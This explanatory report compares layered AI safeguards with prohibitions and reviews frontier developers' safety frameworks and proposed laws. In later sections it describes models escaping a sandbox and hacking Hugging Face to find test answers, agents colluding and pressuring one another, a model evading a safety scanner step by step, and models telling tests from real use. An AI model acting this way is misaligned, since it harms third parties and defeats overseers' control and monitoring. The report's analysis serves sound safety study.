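# Layered safeguards versus prohibitions for managing advanced AI risk

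## What layered safeguards and prohibitions are, and how to compare them

Governments and AI companies worry about advanced AI for several reasons. People can use a capable model to carry out a cyberattack or get help with a biological weapon. A system can also malfunction, and the worst malfunction is what researchers call loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut it down. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds slower, systemic risks, including effects on jobs and human autonomy.

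A government or company can respond to a dangerous activity in two broad ways. It can allow the activity with layered safeguards, which are several protections against the same harm, arranged so that one can fail without the harm occurring. Engineers call this defence in depth. Or it can impose a prohibition, a rule that forbids the activity whatever safeguards surround it. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) uses layered safeguards when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the model's answers and monitors accounts for misuse. A law against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, would be a prohibition.

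The choice is hard partly because AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. An authority can adjust layered safeguards as it learns, but they let the activity go ahead in the meantime, which could be the worse mistake if the harm is irreversible.

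### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of layered safeguards is a row of slices of Swiss cheese. The psychologist James Reason (2000) offered it to doctors in *Human error* as a way to think about medical accidents. Each slice represents one defence, which may be a piece of engineering, such as an alarm or automatic shutdown, a person, such as a pilot or control room operator, or a procedure that people follow. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because another slice is behind it. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through.

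Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-writers built in earlier, such as too few staff or an alarm that nobody trusts, and they can lie dormant for years. An inspector can find a latent condition like an understaffed control room in advance, but nobody can foresee the exact slip an operator will make.

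Nuclear power has one of the most developed systems of layered safeguards. In a water-cooled reactor, four physical barriers hold the radioactive material in: the solid fuel itself, the cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling circuit and the containment. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out five levels of defence for those barriers. First, cautious design and good construction keep the plant running normally. Second, control systems correct any departure from normal operation. Third, if those systems fail, safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers planned for, such as a broken coolant pipe. Fourth, staff try to manage anything worse, above all by protecting the containment. Fifth, emergency responders protect people outside the plant through sheltering and evacuation.

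The group called the independence of these levels a key element, because a failure at one should not spread to the next. It added that having several defences does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. Layers protect only while the people in charge keep them in place. Reason recounts that the operators at Chernobyl in 1986 broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another, which set off the explosion in the core.

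Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), sort protections by the moment at which they act. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps it from reaching a global scale. If both fail, resilience is whatever lets some people survive and rebuild. For a given risk they write the probability of extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe then goes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. The word "then" carries weight here. Because g and e are conditional on the failures before them, the formula holds even for layers that tend to fail together. It goes wrong if someone fills it with the failure rates that each layer would show on its own.

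Halving any one of the three numbers halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending wherever another halving costs least. With a large budget, that usually means spending on all three layers, because the first improvements to each are the cheapest. Large asteroids are one exception. Very little can stop the damage from becoming global after one has struck, so money does more good when spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards.

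Advanced AI may be another exception. The same article includes a scenario in which a system unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such a risk would probably grow in a few large steps, leaving few chances to respond, and an intelligent adversary can also anticipate the survivors' plans. Prevention would then matter far more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list abandoning an accident-prone technology in favour of safer ones as a preventive measure, so the theory of layers already includes prohibition.

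### Kinds of prohibition

Prohibitions differ in how much they forbid. A broad ban forbids building a whole class of AI systems, such as superintelligence. A narrow prohibition forbids one use or behaviour of AI and leaves the technology otherwise legal. A conditional stop halts training or release when a specified danger sign appears, until the developer meets set conditions. "Red line" is a looser, political term for a limit that its proponents say must never be crossed, whether or not it is law. A campaign for global red lines began in September 2025.

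They also differ in whether they apply to how a system is built, how people use it, or how it behaves. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a council on AI separate limits on use from limits on behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives an example of each involving surveillance. The limit on use forbids people from using AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even though the software may be capable of it. The limit on behaviour requires that an AI agent never track the neighbours' movements, even if its owner asks it to for security.

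Limits on use mostly work after the fact, through penalties, as other laws on human conduct do. Limits on behaviour constrain a product, so regulators can also require tests and design features before anyone sells it. Limits on building apply before the forbidden system exists, so nobody can test it, and the law has to name a proxy that an inspector can measure. The common choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like any proxy, it can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

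Some prohibitions are easier to define precisely than others. Russell and the other World Economic Forum contributors want a red line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but they concede that some of their own proposals fall short. For instance, whether advice on weapons of mass destruction is effective depends on what the person asking intends and already knows. Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself without approval, is easier to define because copying is an identifiable act. "Power-seeking" is harder, since a system that obtains more computing power to finish a legitimate task is also gaining resources. *AI governance through global red lines* suggests identifying what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case.

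Once the line is precise, the same post would require developers to prove before release that their system will not cross it. The post says that "probably they cannot" do so for many current systems built on large language models. A narrow prohibition on one behaviour would then be close to a broad ban in effect, because it would keep most current models off the market until somebody invents a way to meet the standard of proof. Supporters would reply that nuclear regulators also set the required level of safety without asking whether the applicant yet knows how to reach it.

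Conditional stops fall between the other kinds and appear in both traditions. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation. The nuclear rule against running a plant with a defence missing has the same form. A conditional stop works only if the danger sign appears in time. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. A stop that depends on test results would then never come into force.

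A government can combine the two approaches by making a prohibition one layer among several. For example, a law can forbid AI help with biological weapons while the developer trains its model to refuse, a filter catches some of what the model lets through, and investigators look for the rest. The World Economic Forum contributors recommend this, with built-in safeguards behind each red line in case the developer's argument for the system's safety is wrong. A single statute can also combine them, as the EU's AI Act does by banning social scoring and regulating many other uses. The remaining question is how much each layer contributes, which depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently.

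### When layers fail together

Layers are attractive because several mediocre safeguards can combine to give very good protection. Suppose a harm occurs only if four safeguards all fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

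Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, run the same calculation with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, and get one joint failure in ten billion. They then suppose that all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, which raises the chance of joint failure to 10%, ten times that of a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

Most real safeguards lie somewhere between those extremes. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that defeats several of them at once, and reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for it, the beta-factor model. A fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats the whole group; the remaining failures are independent. For n safeguards that each fail with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is about

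βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If a tenth of the failures are common-cause (β = 0.1) and each of the four safeguards still fails 10% of the time, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09 to the fourth power, or roughly 0.00007. All four safeguards now fail together about once in 100 times, a hundred times as often as before, although no single safeguard has become less reliable.

Nearly all of that comes from the first term. (PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from an engineering software company's manual, ignores multiple independent failures entirely.) The first term does not contain n, so adding a fifth or even a tenth safeguard would barely change the result. Reducing the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would change it a great deal, and all four would then fail about once in 900. The model is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that every common cause disables the whole group. Rausand's *Common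 Cause Failures* points out that in practice a shared cause may disable some items and leave others working.

Rausand traces shared failures to a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items were open to the same cause. For example, two pressure sensors that draw on one common tap will both miss a dangerous rise if solids plug the tap. Rausand describes the search for coupling factors as a search for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. By that test, two AI safeguards that rely on the same underlying model should be suspected from the start of being open to the same failures. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many techniques for making AI safe do share ways of failing.

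The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011 was a common-cause failure. An earthquake brought down the plant's power lines, and the reactors shut themselves down as they should. Gil recounts in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* that the tsunami then came over walls that were too low and flooded the emergency diesel generators, some of the backup batteries, and the systems that would have told the operators what was happening inside the reactors. Three reactors melted down. The generators and the batteries were separate defences, but the same water could reach both. Fifteen years earlier, the IAEA's advisers had named flooding as a hazard that could impair several levels of defence at once, but the plant's planners had not taken past tsunamis properly into account.

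The nuclear industry kept using layers afterwards. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), on small modular reactors, upholds the principle and asks for adequate independence between the levels. It warns that several small reactors on one site may be more prone to common-cause failures, especially if they share a control room or a pool. In that case, a regulator can learn little from a safety calculation for one reactor about a flood that reaches all of them.

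Another weakness of the Swiss cheese picture for AI is that it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to wait for the holes to line up by chance. People search systematically for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and they can try again after every failure. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, a person who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

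### When some refuse to comply

So far, everyone in the example has used the safeguards. Now suppose that some developers will not, and that a project without safeguards ends in disaster half the time (again an illustrative number, and a very high one). A ban that stops 95% of intended projects leaves 5% that go ahead without safeguards. Half of those end in disaster, so the risk is 2.5% per intended project.

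If 95% of projects adopt the four layers, and a tenth of the layers' failures have a common cause, the 5% that refuse contribute the same 2.5% to the total risk. The 95% that comply add almost 1%, because their safeguards all fail together about once in 100 times. The total is about 3.5%, more than two thirds of it from the projects that refused.

| Rule | Compliance | Risk of disaster per intended project |
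|---|---|---|
| Ban | 80% of projects stop | 10% |
| Ban | 95% stop | 2.5% |
| Ban | 98% stop | 1.0% |
| Four independent layers | 95% adopt them | 2.5% |
| Four layers, a tenth of failures common-cause | 95% adopt them | 3.5% |
| Four layers, a tenth of failures common-cause | 97% adopt them | 2.5% |
| Four layers, a tenth of failures common-cause | all adopt them | 1.0% |

This count slightly overstates the risk under layered safeguards because it treats every joint failure as a disaster. If only half of them ended in disaster, as with the unprotected projects, the 3.5% would fall to 3.0%.

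In this arithmetic, a ban is at least as safe as layers when compliance is equal, because developers who refuse add the same risk under either rule and those who obey a ban add none. The safety case for layers therefore depends on more developers accepting them than would obey a ban. The difference need not be large, since layers that 97% of projects adopt are as safe as a ban that stops 95%. If every project adopted the layers, a ban would have to stop about 98% of projects to be as safe.

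There is reason to expect better compliance with layered safeguards than with prohibitions. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what must be given up to make a system safe, often performance. The higher the tax, the stronger the incentive to avoid it. Their example is a proposal to build only AI of the kind that existed in 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the proposal is hopeless because people have too much to gain from building something better. A broad ban on a technology that people want imposes close to the highest possible safety tax.

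A ban may, however, be easier to check. Verification, in which an outsider checks whether people are following a rule, is fairly simple if the rule forbids a large computing centre from training a certain kind of model. It is much harder if the centre may train the model with adequate safeguards, because the inspector must then judge whether they are adequate. A developer can also adopt layers in name but neglect them, which would wrongly count as compliance in the example. Whether people actually comply more with bans or with layers probably depends on the activity, how many people can carry it out and how much they gain from it.

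The example leaves out several things that could reverse its conclusion, including the benefits lost under a ban. Out of 100 intended projects, the ban at 95% prevents about one disaster that the layers would have let through, but it also stops about 94 projects that would have done no harm. That would be too great a loss to prevent an industrial accident, though most people would accept it to prevent human extinction.

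Risk also accumulates across projects. A 2.5% risk of disaster sounds tolerable for a single project, but over twenty independent projects the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. At 3.5% per project, it is about 50%. If the disaster is irrecoverable, neither rule is good enough at these rates, and a small reduction in the risk per project matters more than it seems to.

Enforcement also creates a risk of abuse. A government that can find and stop 98% of projects, including secret ones, must be able to watch computing centres closely and close them by force. Officials could use those powers against political opponents, to protect a favoured company, or to keep the forbidden technology for the state. Strict layered rules need inspectors too, but a rule that has to stop nearly everyone needs more enforcement power than one that most developers will accept.

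### Questions for comparing rules

Actual laws and company policies do not include percentages, so one can instead compare them by asking how clear each rule's line is, who can see a breach, who can punish it, and how much harm an error in either direction would do.

Clarity comes before the other criteria, because developers cannot obey a rule, and courts cannot enforce it, if nobody can tell what it prohibits. But the things that are easiest to define, such as an amount of training compute, may be only loosely related to the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

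Detecting a breach depends on access to evidence and on whether people report what goes wrong. James Reason argues that the lack of a reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster. For AI, much of the relevant evidence is inside the developer's offices, and outsiders see it only if the developer shares it, an employee reports it, or the law gives inspectors the right to enter.

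A heavy penalty may deter breaches but make the remaining ones harder to find. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that prevention would improve if creating or hiding a catastrophic risk carried more blame, but they add that blame often leads people to conceal things. Someone must also have clear authority to impose the penalty. Gil reports that before the Fukushima accident, Japan had divided responsibility for nuclear safety among several bodies, it was not always clear who had authority, and the regulator had not implemented some of the IAEA's recommendations. Enforcement is harder across borders, since a developer may answer to a government that never accepted the rule. Penalties also work only if somebody is left to impose them, so supporters of red lines want proof in advance wherever the harm could be an irreversible loss of control.

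A rule can mistakenly block something harmless or permit something dangerous. Blocking something harmless hurts the patients, scientists and students who would have used it, most of whom will never know what they missed. A legislature can repeal a mistaken ban, although industries and agencies that have adapted to it may resist. It can also tighten safeguards that prove too weak, if the first serious failure leaves time to do so.

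## Safeguards inside AI companies

A frontier developer has to guard against two main sources of harm from its models: malicious users, who may get a model to help with an attack, and misaligned models, which behave in ways their developer didn't intend and may cause harm that nobody asked for. The two need different protections, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists separately. For instance, checking customers' identities keeps some criminals out but doesn't stop a model from misbehaving during training.

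### The layers from training to release

Protection starts with the training data. A developer can leave out dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, so that the model is less able to help an attacker. The next layer is alignment training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. A variant that scales better uses another AI to rate the answers according to written principles. Alignment training can guard against misuse by teaching a model to refuse requests for malware, and against misalignment by teaching it to stay within the limits of its task.

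OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how often two models refused jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can try again.

Developers use capability tests, which prevent no harm by themselves, to decide which other safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's framework starts with automated tests, each with a warning threshold that the company sets in advance. If the results are worrying or unclear, experts can look more closely. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Tests can also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI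 was also concerned about contamination, where a model has already seen test material in training, so it built a new benchmark from 20 more recent flaws.

Filters are the next safeguard, and they mostly address misuse. A classifier, a program trained to recognise dangerous content, can check the user's request, the model's answer, or the activity inside the model while it writes. Filters also block people who mean no harm. OpenAI expected Astra's filters to slow or stop some legitimate work at first, including work to defend computer systems.

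Monitoring catches what the filters let through, often by looking at a longer stretch of behaviour. Staff and software can follow an account across many conversations to spot a misuser, and can also watch the model, including its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before acting). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which lightweight detectors run constantly and pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful AI investigators. The company says this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI has also described a model that got around an internal safety scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions.

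Security protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or monitors, and can probably train away its refusals. Nearly every other layer therefore depends on weight security. Security also has to keep the model inside its sandbox, an isolated computer environment where developers train and test it.

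Staged release limits how many people can misuse a new ability at once. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This gives defenders some time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

Incident response limits the damage after the other safeguards have failed. Under the rules that OpenAI adopted in August 2026, the most serious monitoring alerts go straight to its safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

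Bengio and colleagues describe layering as a way to make AI systems more robust when no single safeguard is reliable. They report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In such cases, the company releases a model without knowing whether it is dangerous and relies on the safeguards to prevent harm.

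### When the layers were not running

A failure at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that a company can have good safeguards available but not in place. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

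The sandbox was in place but failed because the models found flaws in it that nobody had known about. Two other layers that might have prevented the break-in were missing. OpenAI had not applied the filters, instructions and action reviews that surround its public products, and it had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. The company later found that the public version's instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. It also found that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This second result is somewhat flattering because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors with the incident in mind.

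This was close to what reliability engineers call a common-cause failure, because one choice, to run internal tests under reduced safeguards, removed several protections together. Part of that choice had a reason, since a test of what a model can do is less informative if the model refuses or a filter stops it. Testing therefore conflicts with some of the other safeguards, and a new model has the fewest protections when uncertainty about it is greatest. Monitoring does not conflict with testing in this way, because a monitor can watch a test without changing the result.

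People missed the warnings too. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication between AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools) and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were, and testing resumed. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. James Reason would have called the old arrangements a latent condition. Such arrangements are easy to overlook in a list of technical safeguards. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture.

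Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during testing before release. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

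Better coverage would have helped in July, but it would not help against a weakness that all the layers share. Dung and Mai looked for such weaknesses in the training layer. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, then reasoned through all 49 combinations without running experiments, using published research where it existed.

Two of the techniques are the human and AI feedback described above. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn what the supervisor meant rather than copy its mistakes. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts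 such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. The last, Scientist AI, is a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals.

| Condition for failure | Techniques exposed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
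| A model starts pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
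| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation reduce performance relatively little, but they have five of the seven weaknesses in common, which Dung and Mai attribute to the training process that all three rely on. A company that combines them therefore gets much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but reduce performance so much that a company in a race is unlikely to use them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since dangerous generalisation is the only weakness the two share, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

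The table is limited evidence of whether the techniques would fail together, because two techniques can share a weakness without failing on the same occasion. Dung and Mai did not estimate how often any of them fails. Some entries are also debatable. For example, they write that the AIs in iterated amplification may deceive or collude, yet in the table they mark the technique as free of both problems. They also left out monitoring, capability tests and other controls that apply after training, which are the layers most likely to fail for different reasons.

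The July incident provides some evidence for two of their conditions. OpenAI believes its agents' unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate teamwork training, which would mean the training carried over badly. The agents then pooled their discoveries, and some dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead, though others refused to take part.

This kind of influence matters whenever a developer uses one agent to check another. Suppose two agents each misbehave 2% of the time when tested alone. If their misbehaviour were independent, both would misbehave in about one case in 2,500. If the first agent's misbehaviour led the second astray 40% of the time (an invented figure), both would misbehave in one case in 125. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem.

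To test Dung and Mai's table properly, researchers would have to apply two alignment techniques to the same models and record whether they fail on the same cases. The way the agents influenced one another in July does suggest that AI safeguards could be less independent than they look, especially where one model watches another. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. That may be the only way to keep up with those models, but the defending systems would be similar to the ones they defend against.

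### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see enough to judge a company's layers of safeguards as a whole. One exception is *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published in October. In the risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

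METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. Safeguards and alignment training contributed less.

Limited capability protects against harm, and OpenAI's framework accepts it as one of the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety. But nobody maintains this protection, and companies spend billions of dollars making models more capable, which removes it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. Sixteen months later it could no longer say so about cyberattacks. If METR is right, Anthropic's low risk in July 2026 is little evidence that its next models will be safe, because their safety will depend more on safeguards and alignment training.

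### Promises to stop

Companies have tried to address this by promising to hold back a model that becomes too dangerous for its safeguards. In the terms used earlier, these promises are conditional stops. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these efforts are voluntary, although a few governments have begun to require some of the practices by law.

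OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the "Critical" level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

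OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Employees can report suspected violations, and the company may invite outside testers, but nobody outside the company has a vote on the decision.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was looser than the one before. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate precautions. A new clause also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than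 the rival. These conditions are serious, but OpenAI itself decides whether most of them are met.

Anthropic retreated further, dropping its unilateral commitment to pause training. Its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required a pause if its models' capabilities outran its ability to protect against them. The February 2026 rewrite provides for a delay if Anthropic believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published risk reports like the one METR reviewed. Anthropic still has a capability threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, which it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching in September 2026, and a higher one for novel weapons.

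Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said it would pause further deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before the protections were ready. The September 2025 version puts more weight on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable, and requires an internal review before release. The company has also said that how far it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

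All three companies have thus given themselves more discretion than their first frameworks allowed, and competition is the obvious reason. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses, and the world gains little if a less careful rival takes its place. That argument is reasonable, but every developer can use it, and a promise that lapses when competitors are reckless will not hold when it is most needed.

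### Who decides that the line has been crossed

The Hugging Face incident tested OpenAI's promise. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy supported the same conclusion. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. In its first disclosure, OpenAI had said its own safety committees would review the incident under the framework.

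Under the definition, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Johnston conceded that whether the first condition was met was open to dispute, because the flaws in the Hugging Face case may not have been severe enough. But the second condition has no severity requirement.

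The experts have the better case on the second condition. No person directed the attack, and the models chose the target. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target in the intended sense, or that the threshold concerns a single model's ability. The attack came from many agents, and OpenAI says that pooling their work made them far more capable than any individual agent, so a threshold written for one model at a time may not fit what happened. But if many copies of a model can together do what one cannot, the company they attack is in as much danger as if one model could do it alone.

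On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which had played no part in the incident, and that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been assessed as High. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given the research model behind the break-in that designation.

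OpenAI deactivated the research model, paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when the new security requirements were in place. Activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules had to stop, while others continued. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the Critical designation and 27 days after the first warning. The conditional stop had some force, since OpenAI accepted delays and considerable expense, but it was partial and short. OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also decided when the safeguards were good enough.

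A similar dispute had arisen in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also that the wording was "ambiguous". The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but not as a condition in its list of required safeguards. Johnston raised the point again in July, when the models had operated on their own for days. OpenAI could still dispute whether the safeguards applied, because the framework requires them for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not say whether a test counts as deployment.

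One problem is that the Critical threshold measures what a model can do, not what it did in an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes evading a developer's controls in its definition of loss of control, and the July incident fits that description regardless of its severity level. A stop triggered by such behaviour would be easier to apply than one triggered by an estimate of ability, but it would come later, after at least one model had escaped.

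The company's internal structure also matters, because somebody has to be willing to deliver bad news. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* says that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in July and moved the work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI disputes this account. The article adds that the timing does not prove a link to the incident. The August decision to slow Astra suggests that the process still worked without a single team in charge.

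OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule for itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would stop unless someone had made the case for going on, instead of continuing until someone showed that a threshold had been crossed. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and has yet to settle who would accept or reject them.

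Many people in the industry doubt that companies can manage the risks of advanced AI alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are…*, describes a July statement whose signatories asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing AI development. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and did not ask for a pause at the time. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down by itself, and that the laboratories wanted a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

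## Laws that would let a government block a dangerous model

If no company can credibly slow down by itself, a government can impose a conditional stop from outside. It can let companies build models and give a regulator the power to stop a particular one, rather than ban AI development. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three bills of this kind, but none had become law.

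### What transparency laws cannot stop

American states began with disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require the largest developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a summary of the results and a safety framework explaining how they evaluate those risks, and report serious incidents. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in early 2026. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents SB 53 as a way to "trust, but verify".

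Under a disclosure law, a developer could publish a worrying test result, release the model the next day and still comply. The state can penalise a company for hiding the danger, but these laws give no official the power to block a model's release because it is dangerous.

Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic supported only disclosure at first. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a stricter law would probably have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide the evidence for a better law later. By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for that law, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, reports that this model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

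### Anthropic's testing proposal

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, mainly for the US federal government. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $400 million in AI revenue and an $800 million research budget would be exempt, even if its model were as dangerous as its larger rivals' models. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may eventually need less computing power, and suggests that lawmakers could later add a threshold based on capabilities.

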